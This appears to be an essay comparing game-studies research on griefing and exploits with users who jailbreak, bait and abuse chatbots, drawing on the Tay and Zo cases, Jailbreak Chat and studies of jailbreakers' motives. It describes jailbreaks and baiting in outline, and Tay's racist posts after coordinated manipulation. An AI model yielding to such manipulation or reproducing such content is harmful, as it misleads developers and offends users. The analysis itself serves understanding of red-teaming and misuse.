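# Transgressive play and the users who jailbreak, bait and abuse AI assistants

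## What transgressive play is, and what users do to assistants

Transgressive play is a term from game studies for play that breaks a game's rules or design, its players' norms, or common ideas of what play should be. Some users treat chatbots and AI assistants in ways that look similar. They try to get around the rules, coax out an embarrassing line to show others, or insult the machine, and some of them describe this as a game. Game scholars wrote about cheats and saboteurs for years before ChatGPT appeared, so their work is a natural place to look for an account of these users.

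An early and notorious case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Microsoft gave Tay the slang of a teenage girl and designed it to pick up more language from the people who wrote to it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), the first few hours were harmless small talk. Then someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Tay soon began posting similar language, sometimes without prodding. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Microsoft suspended the account after about sixteen hours and more than 95,000 tweets. It is unclear how many were offensive,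 as the IEEE Spectrum article gives only "a troubling percentage".

Microsoft's first statement, quoted in DW's *A racist machine*, blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Zoë Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of online abuse, held Microsoft responsible, arguing that a company that puts a learning chatbot on a platform full of abusive language should expect the bot to learn some of it. Users did set out to spoil Tay, but Microsoft had also done little to prepare for them.

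### Jailbreaking, baiting and abuse

Baiting means leading an assistant into an embarrassing or offensive reply, usually to show it to others, as the 4chan posters did with Tay. The word "abuse", which Microsoft's statement used for the Tay incident, is more useful for insults, threats or degrading treatment aimed at the assistant itself. A baiter's aim is to get the reply, but someone who spends a lunch break telling a bank's chatbot that it is worthless is abusing it however it replies.

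Jailbreaking means getting an AI model to produce what its developer trained or instructed it to withhold. The withheld material may be dangerous, such as directions for building a weapon, but it doesn't have to be. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) describes how Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, eventually used a jailbreak to get ChatGPT to predict the winner of a college basketball tournament, which it would not do otherwise. Alex Albert, then a computer science student at the University of Washington, even used jailbreaks for something ChatGPT would do anyway, imitating Ernest Hemingway, because he thought the jailbroken version read more like the real Hemingway.

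In practice, users combine these acts. A user may jailbreak a model to get a shocking line for a screenshot and swear at it along the way.

A refusal is an assistant's reply that declines all or part of a request. When Metz's article appeared, ChatGPT would decline to explain how to pick a lock, saying that doing so was illegal. Tay's successor Zo, which Microsoft ran on social networks from 2016 to 2019, refused more crudely. Microsoft set it to shut down talk of politics and religion, and if a user kept pressing, Zo would leave the conversation with a line such as "im better than u bye". Users already inclined to treat the exchange as a contest could easily take such a line as a challenge.

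Red teaming is attacking a system to find its weaknesses so that they can be fixed. A red teamer and a jailbreaker may type the same words, but they differ in their purpose and in whether their results reach somebody who can fix the fault. OpenAI has not always distinguished between the two. In 2023 its president, Greg Brockman, reposted one of Albert's messages about jailbreaks and commented that "democratized red teaming" was one reason the company released its models.

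### Aarseth and the implied player

The phrase "transgressive play" had a mild meaning when it entered games research. According to *Transgressive Play*, a survey of the term by the game scholar Kristine Jørgensen (2022), Kurt Squire and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used it in 2003 to describe learners who temporarily set social rules aside to try out new roles. Four years later, the phrase became widely used and took on a more combative meaning.

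Espen Aarseth's *I Fought the Law* (2007) starts from the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's idea that a game masters its players. Chess players, for example, accept that only certain moves exist. Aarseth combined this idea with the literary theorist Wolfgang Iser's concept of the implied reader to describe the implied player, the player a game's design expects and accommodates. Debus (2018), in *Implied play styles*, quotes the definition of this role as "a set of expectations that the player must fulfill" for the game to have its effect. The role also limits where the real person can go and what they can choose. On Debus's reading, these limits include moral choices and turns of the story as well as the paths a character can walk. A racing game, for instance, implies a player who drives forward round the track. Someone who turns round and drives at the oncoming traffic is still playing the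 game, but not in the role the game implies.

Aarseth argued that a game works only if its players behave in certain ways, so everyone who plays gives up some freedom. But real people are never identical with the role a game gives them, and some push back by breaking rules, using bugs or playing in a style the designer never foresaw. Aarseth called this "a symbolic gesture against the tyranny of the game" and saw it as a way for players to recover a sense of who they are. He allowed that the recovery may be an illusion, since players can rebel only through the game's own mechanisms. He also held that transgressive play is the core expression of the struggle between players and the function the game assigns them. This claim is about what such play means, not how many players engage in it.

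An assistant has something like an implied user. Microsoft imagined a user for Tay who wanted to chat about music and Pokémon. With current assistants, the implied user's role becomes visible mostly when the assistant refuses a request, because a refusal marks something the developer did not want users to ask for. Albert told Metz that he saw a refusal as a puzzle he could solve. This is very close to what Aarseth's player does, who discovers the edge of the role and tests it.

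The concept of transgressive play fits AI assistants imperfectly. A game's limits are written in its code and don't change until the next patch. An assistant's limits come largely from training and are uneven. One jailbreak that Metz describes could get past the restrictions of ChatGPT's original model but appeared to work only occasionally on the newer GPT-4. The user's role is also ambiguous. OpenAI told Metz that it encourages people to push the limits of its models and learns from what they do, but it also warns, suspends or bans users who keep sending prompts that violate its policies. By that account, a person who tries one jailbreak out of curiosity may still be in the role OpenAI intends, but probably isn't by the hundredth attempt.

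### Play against the design

Jørgensen distinguishes three senses in which scholars use the term. In Aarseth's sense, play is transgressive when it goes against the design of a game.

David Myers, a scholar of computer games, was interested in exploits, meaning uses of a flaw or unforeseen feature to gain something the designers did not intend. Exploiters, as Jørgensen quotes Myers, "break the rules while engaging (rather than destroying) the game code". They need the game to keep running, unlike a player who stops following the rules by unplugging the computer. In the online role-playing game World of Warcraft, one guild, a standing team of players, found positions from which it could attack monsters that could not strike back. The rest of the game worked as before, and the guild collected its rewards. The game's support staff, who had warned the guild the night before, announced that they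 would not tolerate the trick. Such a trick violates what Myers called the "spirit" of the game, as players and designers understand it, even where the software permits it.

Jailbreaks have the same structure. A jailbreaker has no use for a crashed chatbot and wants the model to stay fluent and helpful in every respect except the one under attack. Riedl, for example, exploited the way Microsoft's Bing chatbot drew on web pages. He got it to list Roko's Basilisk, the malevolent AI of a well-known thought experiment, as one of his notable friends, while it continued to function normally.

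According to Stenros's summary of Myers in *Playfulness, Play, and Games* (2015), players try to break rules partly to find out where the limits are. Most users of an assistant have never seen its full rules, and much of what looks like attack may be this sort of probing.

Counterplay is a broader term, which Meades (2013), in *Playing Against the Grain*, defines as playing digital games against the encoded algorithms that govern their proper use. The forms he lists are incendiary user-made content, grief-play, cheating, glitching, modding and hacking. Meades interviewed and observed people who did these things on the Xbox 360. Counterplay is a social practice, whereas Myers's exploit is a kind of move. Glitchers, for example, form teams and make videos of their finds, such as a way out of the area that the designers had walled off. The equivalent among chatbot users is Jailbreak Chat, a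 website that Albert set up in early 2023. He posted jailbreaks he had written or seen on forums, visitors added their own, and everyone could vote them up or down according to how well they worked. Albert's newsletter about jailbreaks had several thousand followers within about two months. Meades also records that penalties for counterplay range from expulsion from a game to criminal conviction. OpenAI's sequence of warning, suspension and ban falls in the lower part of that range.

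### Play against other people

In Jørgensen's second sense, players transgress against fellow players. The standard example is griefing, which Jørgensen and Karlsen define in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2018 collection, as taking pleasure in sabotaging other players' experience of a game. This pleasure distinguishes griefing from what Marcus Carter calls treacherous play, in which a player betrays an ally to gain an advantage within the game.

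Jørgensen and Karlsen begin their chapter with a case from *ARK: Survival Evolved*, a multiplayer game about castaways on an island with dinosaurs. One player shot another with a tranquilliser, handcuffed him and filled his inventory with stones, so that he could neither move nor open his map to tell rescuers where he was. Dying would have freed him, because he would have come back to life elsewhere, so the captor force-fed him whenever his health ran low. This went on for hours while the prisoner pleaded for help on the public chat channel. When he asked why, the captor answered, "I hate Americans."

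The captor broke no rule of the game. Play against other people is therefore independent of play against the design, and a developer who closes every loophole may still have griefers. *ARK* also illustrates what Stenros calls one-sided play, an encounter that only one of the parties treats as play. Stenros's own examples are mostly from outside games, such as older siblings who humiliate younger ones during rough play, or a bully who says afterwards that it was only play. Stenros thinks the bully may be telling the truth, though this doesn't help the victim.

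The play in the Tay case was one-sided. The 4chan posters were enjoying themselves, but Microsoft was running an experiment in what it called conversational understanding, and the Twitter users who complained had found racist messages in a public place. Neither had agreed to a game. It is much harder to identify a second party when a user insults an assistant in a private conversation. If the assistant is simply a thing, the user is playing alone with an object, as a child does with a doll. But treating the assistant as an object does not show that it is one. Stenros notes that carnivores play with smaller animals this way, treating the other animal as an object, and a mouse has its own point of view whether or not the cat takes it into account.

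### Play against the idea of play

The remaining sense, which Stenros developed in 2018, is the widest. Play is transgressive in this sense if it falls short of the ideal that play is positive and free of consequences. Many people, including scholars, assume that play is by nature like this, an error Jørgensen calls the fallacy of play. Stenros's examples include play that is dangerous or violent, play that has become dull routine, and play that serves an external goal. They also include roller coasters, on the grounds that bodily thrills do not fit the idea of play as cultured.

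A category that includes both bare-knuckle fighting and roller coasters is too broad to help predict much about anybody, but some of the types within it are useful. Play in the service of an external goal describes a hobbyist who starts to jailbreak for pay, and routine play describes someone trying the two-hundredth variation of a failed prompt. The two types that matter most for assistants are brink play and taboo play, which differ in whether the excuse "it's only a game" works.

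In brink play, people do something that would normally break a norm, and those around them let it pass because it is presented as play. The usual example is Twister, the party game in which players put their hands and feet on coloured circles and end up tangled with people they would not otherwise touch. Stenros remarks that such players toy with norms without necessarily breaking them, so in 2015 he hesitated to count brink play as bad play. An example involving chatbots is Albert's use of jailbreaks to get detailed instructions for turning all humans into paperclips. The request is monstrous if taken literally, but anybody who recognises the reference to a stock thought experiment about runaway AI takes it as a joke.

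Stenros, as quoted by Jørgensen, defines taboo play as "actions that are unacceptable even when marked as play", and the topics named are incest, rape and racism. Jørgensen adds that games built around such topics arguably count as taboo play too. One is *RapeLay*, a 2006 game that drew wide criticism for its treatment of rape. Tay's posts about Hitler are the chatbot counterpart, because they outraged users even though everyone could see that the account belonged to a bot with a joke persona.

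Whether a stunt is brink play or taboo play depends a good deal on who sees it. A reply may pass as a joke among friends who watched someone coax it out of an assistant, but offend strangers who see a screenshot of it. Baited replies are especially likely to reach strangers because they are meant to be shared.

### Description and blame

Jørgensen states that "transgressive play" is a descriptive term, so calling something transgressive play does not in itself mean that it is wrong. She also states that norm-breaking play can liberate people as well as exclude them. Her examples of liberating play include Jenny Sundén's study of gay players who adapted large online games to their own interests and identities, and the streamer Kaceytron, who made viewers' abuse of her part of her act. Jørgensen and Karlsen observe that in Kaceytron's case it is no longer clear who is transgressing against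 whom.

Scholars do not fully agree about how neutral the vocabulary can be. Stenros chose "bad play" as his general label in 2015 to acknowledge openly that people put acts into this category on moral grounds, although he held that playfulness itself is neither good nor bad. Jørgensen and Karlsen report a different complaint from Holger Pötzsch, that the common definitions do not explain how something becomes transgressive for a particular person in a particular context. His criticism is fair, and it is relevant to assistants because the developer, the user and the public may each hold a different norm. Riedl's basketball forecast went against ChatGPT's restrictions but would strike most people as harmless, while the campaign against Tay offended nearly everybody. Both count as transgressive play, so a company cannot use the label alone to decide which of the two to punish.

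Meades found that people often talk about counterplay as a pathogen, something hostile and infectious that threatens games. He argued that this way of talking hides the pleasures and justifications that the players themselves report, though he acknowledged that counterplay disrupts games and is costly to remedy.

### Who has compared the two groups

Jailbreakers themselves make the comparison with games. Albert told Metz that getting an answer the model would otherwise withhold was "kind of like a video game", as if he had "just unlocked that next level". Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, instead saw Albert and others like him as successors to the phone phreaks, who began hacking telephone systems in the 1950s. She said much of what she saw was "playful hacker behavior", though she thought less playful uses were possible too.

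This evidence is thin. Albert's remark is one enthusiast's description of himself, and Burrell's is an expert's impression from the first months of ChatGPT that traces jailbreakers to hackers rather than griefers. The game scholars were writing about games, and Jørgensen's survey dates from April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. So far, only similar definitions connect the two groups. A proper test would have to check, for example, whether people who jailbreak assistants are more likely than others to exploit and grief in games, or whether both groups give the same reasons when they answer the same questions.

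The resemblance is also much stronger for some acts than for others. Jailbreaking closely matches play against the design, and it too depends on the rule it breaks, since there would be nothing to jailbreak if a model refused nothing. Baiting resembles exploits in its method and one-sided play in its effect on bystanders. Abuse fits poorly because an insult doesn't have to get past any safeguard, and a private chat has no fellow player whose game it could spoil. Abuse could count only as play that offends against the idea of play, a sense broad enough to include roller coasters.

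## What game research found about griefing, rule-bending and player norms

Most of the evidence on transgressive players comes from massively multiplayer online role-playing games (MMORPGs), in which thousands of people share one persistent world. Researchers have surveyed and interviewed these players, and a few have joined in.

### What players count as griefing

Foo and Koivisto's *Defining grief play in MMORPGs* (2004) compared how players and developers understood griefing. Their definition, quoted on the bibliography site Grafiati, covers "play styles that disrupt another player's gaming experience", usually on purpose. They included harassment, scamming, power imposition (displaying superiority over a weaker player) and a subtler form called greed play. In greed play, only the griefer benefits but doesn't set out to disrupt anyone, for example by waiting where monsters appear and killing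 them all while others are trying to finish a quest.

Intention is hard to judge from outside. An abstract on Grafiati mentions players who set a monster on somebody they consider rude or unskilled, which they may see as teaching a lesson. The setting also matters, since killing another player is the point of some games and unacceptable in others. The developers of EVE Online, a game about trade and war in space, permit theft, scams and corporate spying, and expect players to look after themselves. In a post on Zen of Design (2011), a game designer points out that griefing also happens in board games at home, such as when somebody playing the cooperative game Pandemic refuses to help. The host can stop inviting that person, but the operator of a public server has to find another remedy.

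Researchers have not agreed on a vocabulary either. *Culturally Justified Hate* (2024), a report from the nonprofit Take This, notes that some taxonomies of toxic behaviour in games have three items and others as many as ten. This makes it hard to compare how common the behaviour is across studies.

Players largely agree that some acts are griefing. In a survey that the game researchers Leigh Achterbosch, Charlynn Miller and Peter Vamplew report in *Participant Observation of Griefing in a Journey Through World of Warcraft*, about 90 percent of respondents called verbal harassment griefing, and as many said the same of team disruption, such as deliberately getting one's own group killed. The figure was 87.7 percent for scamming and 86.1 percent for spamming the chat channels. But only 14.6 percent considered monopolising monsters griefing, while 35.7 percent said it was not and the rest said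 it depended.

The answers also depend on who is asked. *Ganking, corpse camping and ninja looting* (2013), by the same team, compared self-described griefers with victims. (Ganking is killing a player who has no chance of winning.) The griefers were more likely to call such acts a part of the game that people had to learn to accept. Rubin and Camm's *Deception in video games* found a similar gap in 80 forum posts and ten interviews. The griefers mostly wrote about their acts in positive or neutral terms, while the interviewees, mostly victims, associated griefing with harassment or displays of power.

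Achterbosch also spent just over 490 hours playing World of Warcraft between 2013 and 2016, without telling the other players he was studying them. Much stronger opponents repeatedly killed his character near a portal he had to pass through. Later he met a player who attacked weaker characters in a town and then slipped into a private farm where the town's guards could not follow. Achterbosch and other victims hid in their own farms, ambushed him, and killed him. "It was kind of fun," Achterbosch and colleagues write. He once helped a friend kill an opponent who was busy with a quest, reasoning that the game allowed it. Participants in his larger study had often used the same defence.

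These are one player's notes on one game, so they can't show how often such things happen. But the same person is victim, avenger and aggressor within a single playthrough, which a survey that sorts people into griefers and victims will miss.

### Why players do it

The best-known account of players' motives comes from Richard Bartle, who helped create the first text-based multiplayer world. In 1996 he proposed four types of player: achievers, explorers, socialisers and killers. The types differ in whether players prefer to act on things or interact with them, and whether their interest is in the game world or in other people. Killers prefer to act on other people. Bartle later split each type in two. According to *Bartle taxonomy of player types*, killers divide into politicians, who want a big, good reputation, and griefers, who vaguely want "a big, bad reputation" and so need people to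 hear about what they did.

Bartle's types are a designer's theory. Nick Yee, who later surveyed thousands of online players, objected in *A Model of Player Motivations* that traits Bartle grouped into one type may not go together and that the types may overlap. In *Faces of Grief*, Yee argued that achievers and griefers both enjoy power, but achievers get it from items and abilities, while griefers get it from dominating or tricking other people. The two motives were moderately correlated (.40) among 1,995 players, which suggests that many people have some of both.

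*A taxonomy of griefer type by motivation* (Achterbosch, Miller and Vamplew, 2017) instead drew on players' reports, from a survey of 1,188 players and interviews with 15. It identified eight types of griefer, including two that were new to the literature, the retaliator and the elitist. A retaliator may recently have been a victim, as Achterbosch was before the ambush.

*Under the bridge* (2018), an interview study of 22 self-confessed trolls in online games, also found revenge to be a main motive, along with personal enjoyment and thrill-seeking. Trolling appeared to perpetuate itself, with help from the wider community. Boredom may contribute too. In World of Warcraft, Achterbosch saw hardly any sabotage of group missions when they were new, but it became more frequent as players tired of them.

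All of these studies rely on self-reports, and the trolls who agree to an interview may be unusually reflective or proud. The evidence is good enough to conclude that griefers don't all share one motive, but not to estimate how much griefing comes from each motive.

### Cheating and the dispute over exploits

The game scholar Mia Consalvo asked players what they regarded as cheating for her book *Cheating* (2007) and found that they disagreed. The strictest players objected to any outside help, even a published walkthrough. Others allowed such help but objected to tampering with the game's code. Still others thought cheating requires another person to cheat, so they could use cheat codes when playing alone and still condemn them in a multiplayer match. People cheated because they were stuck, wanted to skip a dull stretch, enjoyed having unlimited power, or wanted to beat somebody.

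Exploits are harder to classify because the player alters nothing. Defenders argue that the software permits exploits and that anyone who learns of one can use it. They also see exploiting as a skill, since some exploits take a long time to find or quick fingers to perform. Some add that using an exploit heavily is the fastest way to get it fixed, because it produces so many complaints. Opponents reply that an exploit goes against the spirit of the game and gives an unfair advantage. A community manager for World of Warcraft called the effect of exploits on a game's community "devastating".

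Developers have accepted some exploits and acted against others. Players of the *Tribes* shooting games discovered they could slide across the terrain at great speed, a technique called skiing, and the developers later supported it. When players of the role-playing game *EverQuest II* found a way to duplicate money, the developers removed large amounts of it to bring down inflation. During a test of *Ultima Online* in 1997, a player killed Lord British, a character the designers had meant to be invincible. The company later banned the player, saying he had exploited bugs without reporting them.

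An exploit can involve both skill and cheating, so the argument over which it is seems partly mistaken. Skiing and duplicating money each took some ingenuity, but only duplicating money damaged an economy that other players depended on. Another consideration, from the Lord British case, is whether the player told anyone who could fix the fault. Many players have a reason not to, because a fix would end their advantage.

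### The hated Twixt

David Myers, who taught media studies at Loyola University, made himself the subject of an experiment on player norms. He had been playing City of Heroes, an online superhero game, for several years as a character called Twixt. In 2006 the game gained a zone where heroes and villains were meant to fight for control of fortified positions. Many players had their own customs there, including a disapproval of "droning", which meant teleporting an opponent next to a computer-controlled guard that destroyed him instantly.

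Myers had Twixt ignore the customs and do whatever the game and its moderators allowed in order to win. He adapted the method of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who in the 1960s had students break everyday conventions to see how people restored order. Over about a year on three servers, Twixt won the zone hundreds of times, while his opponents won it fewer than twenty times in total.

The reaction was severe on all three servers. Players insulted Twixt, reported him to the moderators, and campaigned against him on the forums. When he posted the game's own combat log, several players it listed as defeated denied losing. One player threatened to kill him in real life. According to The Escapist, others accused him of paedophilia and tried to find his name and address. NCsoft, the game's publisher, tried to stop the abuse but could not stop all of it.

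Myers concluded that social rules stifle play. *Play Redux is Solo-Play*, Wirman's review of Myers's later book, describes his concern that the norms of multiplayer games threaten the natural and "selfish" essence of play. On this view, the players who hounded Twixt, rather than Twixt, had stopped playing the game.

*Transgressive Behavior*, a post on the blog Broken Toys, gave a less flattering explanation, quoting Twixt gloating over his victories and announcing that he would return to "gank the noobies", or kill beginners. It also disputed Myers's claim that droning carried no penalty, saying that players lost some of their progress when computer-controlled enemies killed them. The blogger later conceded that this might not apply to the drones, but said that Twixt also teleported people into ordinary monsters, where it did. Droning may not have been typical of Twixt. In the forum thread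 *Myers (Twixt) Behavioral CoX Study*, Myers told players that a typical tally was 24 villains defeated for one death, and that none of the 24 defeats were due to drones or monsters.

The study can't separate these explanations because Myers had no comparison character who used the same tactics politely. He repeated the experiment on three servers, so one bad-tempered community probably wasn't to blame, but Twixt taunted players on all three. Some players may also have been annoyed for practical reasons. The Alexandrian, a blog about games, notes that Twixt's tactics interfered with players who used the zone to collect rewards or socialise with the other side.

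The criticism does not overturn the finding that moderators enforced a written ban on obscene language but took no action over droning, while many players broke that ban to punish droning. A player in *'Twixt'?*, another forum thread, defended the players' priority, writing that others might see a violation of accepted norms as "a form of inventing new rules". The player also thought Myers met his own definition of a griefer.

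Myers's method also drew objections from other scholars. In *Approaching Grief Play*, Meades cites the outcry over Twixt as a reason he did not take part in griefing. He interviewed griefers and their victims instead.

### Policing who belongs

Players who abused Twixt thought they were defending their community. Kelly Boudreau, a game scholar, has argued that much toxic behaviour has a similar motive. According to Jørgensen's account of her 2018 chapter, players use offensive language or spoil somebody's game to police how others play. Boudreau calls this "boundary keeping" in her subtitle. The boundary may be one of skill, as when Achterbosch asked his group for directions in an unfamiliar dungeon and some of them called him a "n00b", an insulting word for a beginner, and told him to look at his map.

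Players may also use abuse to enforce norms about identity. Tucker (2011) studied homophobia, racism and sexism in online games and interpreted griefing as a way to police competitive spaces that white, heterosexual men have traditionally dominated. Victims of this kind of abuse can't satisfy the abuser by playing better. Both studies are qualitative, so they show that toxicity can enforce norms, but not how much of it does.

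People can also form groups around being outsiders. In *The 'White-eyed' Player Culture*, Lin and Sun studied a label that Taiwanese players apply to griefers and other offenders. "White-eyed" refers to eyes with no pupils, which look without seeing. Some players embraced the label and formed their own griefer groups, and Lin and Sun saw them as rebels against the rules of the game.

### A server where griefing is normal

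In Minecraft, players build things out of blocks, and many servers forbid them to wreck each other's work. The server 2b2t, which opened in December 2010, has almost no rules. Players destroy whatever they find and use modified software that lets them see through walls. They have put lava and traps throughout the area where newcomers arrive, so a beginner may need several hours and many deaths to get out. The journalist Roisin Kiberd suggested in Newsweek that enduring this is part of the appeal.

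Even so, the regulars have attachments and resentments. In June 2016 a popular YouTuber posted a video of himself playing on the server, and thousands of his viewers followed. Some of them destroyed bases and monuments that had stood for years. The longtime players, who had spent those years raiding one another, banded together and killed the newcomers as they arrived. They also blocked the entrance with obstacles and put up obscene displays, hoping YouTube would take the videos down. The server's operator said he approved of the chaos. But players also hold an event each year around April Fools' Day, when they move to a different map and cooperate.

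The operator's tolerance had limits too. In 2018 a group of players found a flaw that eventually let them track everyone on the server. They located some 15,000 bases. They kept the flaw secret for about three years, inventing explanations for the raids it made possible. The operator closed it in July 2021. In December 2025 the server also banned hateful symbols and speech, at the request of Minecraft's developer, and began filtering its chat.

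Most of what is known about 2b2t comes from journalists and the players' own chronicles, which tend to cover dramatic events. The evidence still suggests that griefing doesn't always break a community's norms. Destroying a stranger's house is not unusual on 2b2t, though the owner may still be upset.

### Does calling it play excuse it?

One objection to this research is that the word "play" makes harassment sound harmless. Jørgensen and Karlsen point out that the captor in *ARK*, who kept another player handcuffed for hours, could have said it was only a game. That would have excused him and implied that his prisoner was taking things too seriously. Jørgensen cites several studies in which people used play to mask harassment and discrimination. Many researchers avoid the problem by writing about toxicity or online abuse instead of play.

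Game scholars reply, as already mentioned, that the term is descriptive. Leaving play out of the description also makes it harder to explain how the excuse works or why the abuser is enjoying himself. Players don't always accept the excuse for their own actions. "Guilt in *DayZ*", Marcus Carter and Fraser Allison's chapter in the collection edited by Jørgensen and Karlsen, analyses survey answers about killing other players in the survival game *DayZ*. It describes players trying to rationalise acts that had overstepped their own ethical limits, which they would not have needed to do if the game setting removed all responsibility.

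The reply works for research but less well for moderation. A scholar can call harassment play and still condemn it, but a harasser may hear only the first part. Whether calling harassment play makes it more acceptable is an open question. *Culturally Justified Hate* notes a lack of evidence on what happens when a culture treats toxic behaviour as normal.

### Four expectations for chatbots

If people treat AI assistants the way some players treat games, four things should be true of those people. These predictions come from research on games, and evidence about chatbots could count against any of them.

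**Motives are mixed.** Two users may send an assistant the same hostile message for different reasons, such as curiosity in one case and anger over an earlier refusal in the other. The same user's motives may also change from one day to the next. It is unlikely that nearly all jailbreaking, or nearly all abuse, has a single cause.

Someone who wants a bad reputation gets little from a conversation that nobody else will read. Baiting should therefore depend heavily on whether users can share the result and get attention for it. Insults in a private chat are harder to explain this way. If they are common among users who never show them to anyone, the griefer who plays to a crowd is a poor model for those users.

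**Attackers have norms of their own.** Groups of jailbreakers probably have views about who deserves credit for a technique, whether to publish it, and which requests go too far. The 2b2t regulars show why we shouldn't expect too much of such norms. They protected old monuments from newcomers, but that did little to help beginners who were struggling to find food and avoid lava pits.

**Written rules differ from the rules people follow.** Users will probably learn what is allowed more from what the assistant does and what others seem to get away with than from a usage policy. As with Twixt, a company may forbid things that its users regard as fair, and users may be furious about conduct that no policy mentions.

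## Sorting users by motive

A message rarely shows why somebody sent it. An operator who finds "you stupid bot" in a log cannot tell whether the sender was laughing or furious. Researchers have tried to identify users' motives by reading whole chat logs, asking people, and reading what users tell each other. The results differ, partly because each method covers different people.

### Motives in Zo's logs

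The most detailed evidence from logs concerns Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that refused to talk about politics and religion. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) describes an analysis of the complete chat logs of 2,000 of the roughly one million people who chatted one-to-one with Zo in its first year. The team took 500 users from each of four messaging channels and balanced the sample between light and heavy users, so the percentages describe this sample rather than everyone who talked to Zo.

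Seven analysts and two managers began with 100 logs. For each user they wrote a card naming the main motive in a word or two, then sorted the cards into clusters on a whiteboard. They ended up with seven motives and 18 subtypes, and wrote a fictional persona for each major subtype to help the judges picture it. Three judges then read each of the 2,000 logs and assigned the user one motive. If they disagreed, more judges read the log until three agreed or seven had read it. The judges reached no decision on 133 users.

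About a quarter of users had tried Zo briefly and lost interest. Among the rest, 31 percent mainly wanted conversation, 17 percent were testing Zo, and 16 percent were trolling. Another 12 percent came for Zo's games and other built-in skills, 10 percent for sexual chat, and 9 percent for companionship. Abuse accounted for 4 percent according to the paper's text, but 10.1 percent according to a table. The table's figure can't be right, because the other six motives add up to 95.2 percent, which leaves 4.8 for abuse. It may be a copying mistake, since the figure for sexual chat is also 10.1.

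Trolls baited Zo into saying something inappropriate so they could post it on social media and embarrass Microsoft. They usually went through touchy subjects such as drugs, race and politics until Zo engaged with one, then tried variations to get the worst possible reply. Some belonged to coordinated groups and reported weak points back to them. The analysts put alt-right trolls in a separate subtype. These trolls were excited when Zo seemed racist and disgusted when it seemed liberal, and they threatened to publish personal details of Microsoft's engineers.

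Brinkman and Grudin thought the abusers wanted to release emotion, to feel superior to the machine, or both. They divided them into three subtypes:

- **Venting.** These users were looking for a fight. They often began with harmless small talk, turned on Zo at the slightest provocation, and ignored its attempts to apologise.
- **Manipulating.** These users tried to break Zo down over time, with lines such as "Call me master", in a way that reminded the analysts of brainwashing. A few were among the most engaged people in the whole study. They chatted almost daily, developed complicated stories, and noticed small changes in Zo's behaviour after software updates.
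- **Raging.** These users mostly cursed, often in capital letters, and many never had a meaningful exchange with Zo at all. They went on cursing whether or not it replied.

Other users besides the trolls also treated Zo as an opponent. Some in the conversation group liked to argue with it about controversial topics and were gratified when it seemed to change its mind. Some technical testers showed a sense of victory when they "defeated" it. The 16 percent figure therefore probably undercounts playful adversaries, even within this sample. It also includes some users who were not harmless, given the threats against the engineers.

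### Why trolls looked like testers

The first three judges agreed on only 20 percent of users, and 30 percent needed six or seven judges. Under the rule Brinkman and Grudin describe, three votes out of seven could decide a user's motive, so some of the labels are weak. Judges disagreed most often about general testing, which was also the main alternative when they disagreed about a troll.

One reason is that almost everybody began by testing. People asked Zo for the capital of India, or what one plus one was, and most of them later found something else they wanted from it. Trolls have to test too, because they need to find a weak point before they can exploit it. Someone who asks about heroin might wonder how Zo will handle the subject or hope to embarrass Microsoft with the reply. A tester then tends to move on to another topic, while a troll who gets a promising answer keeps pressing. If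 Zo deflected every attempt, the judges may never have seen that difference.

Trolls also disguised themselves. Some held long, friendly conversations with the bot. Brinkman and Grudin suggest this may have been a way to earn its trust, or perhaps just a break from trolling. The trolls' usual goal was a screenshot on social media, which the log would not show.

Microsoft's automatic blocks were also a poor guide to motive. The system answered problem messages with canned deflections, but raging users and people seeking sexual chat triggered it more often than trolls did, because the trolls tried to avoid it. An operator who sorts users by how often a filter catches them will find the angry ones first and miss the most skilful baiters.

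Timing is a more useful clue to motive. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, analysed about 777,000 English conversations, mostly from a website where people compare language models. Hostility to the model was uncommon. Jailbreak attempts were concentrated in the first message, while insults and threats built up over a session, which the researchers interpret as the difference between planned misuse and frustration.

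This is a sensible way to tell an angry user from someone who came to attack, but it doesn't separate playful attackers from malicious ones, since both can arrive with a prompt ready. Many people did not write their own prompts. Zeng and colleagues found only 2,199 distinct texts among 6,403 messages flagged as jailbreaks. Someone who pastes in a well-known template is probably not doing it for the pleasure of invention, though they may still enjoy seeing it work.

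Researchers can judge intent better when users comment on their own chats. In *Interrogating AI*, Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng (2025) studied 372 posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum, all from before a January 2023 update that tightened the chatbot's restrictions, and classified 201 as playful. The prompts were often dry and emotionless, so the researchers had to read the user's remarks and the comments below to recognise sarcasm or mockery. Only 27 of the 201 playful posts involved tricking ChatGPT, mostly to get round its restrictions. Another 37 challenged its abilities; one user, for example, tried and failed to convince it that 27 is not a prime number. Many more were jokes, impersonations, or questions about what ChatGPT "thought" of itself.

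### What jailbreakers say about themselves

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the study appeared in a journal in 2025. The interviewees included machine learning engineers, students, an artist, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems), and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked the models in their own time because they enjoyed it.

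Curiosity was a major motive. One interviewee described wondering whether a model would do a certain thing, then spending an hour or two absorbed in something he hadn't meant to try. Fun was another motive. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one interviewee. Another user asked for a fight scene between Drax and Tom Bombadil from *The Lord of the Rings*. The model would only have the two sit in the woods and discuss their feelings, which the user found funnier than the fight he had wanted.

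Some interviewees played games with a fixed target, such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead or turn the world into paper clips. One of them set these challenges for friends and family. Another target was a recipe for methamphetamine, a request that would look much worse to someone reading the log than it did to the players.

Many interviewees also said they worried about what the models might do. One wanted the public to see that the safeguards failed against a clever opponent, so that nobody would believe OpenAI had its systems under control. Others had professional reasons, or hoped their experiments would lead to a job.

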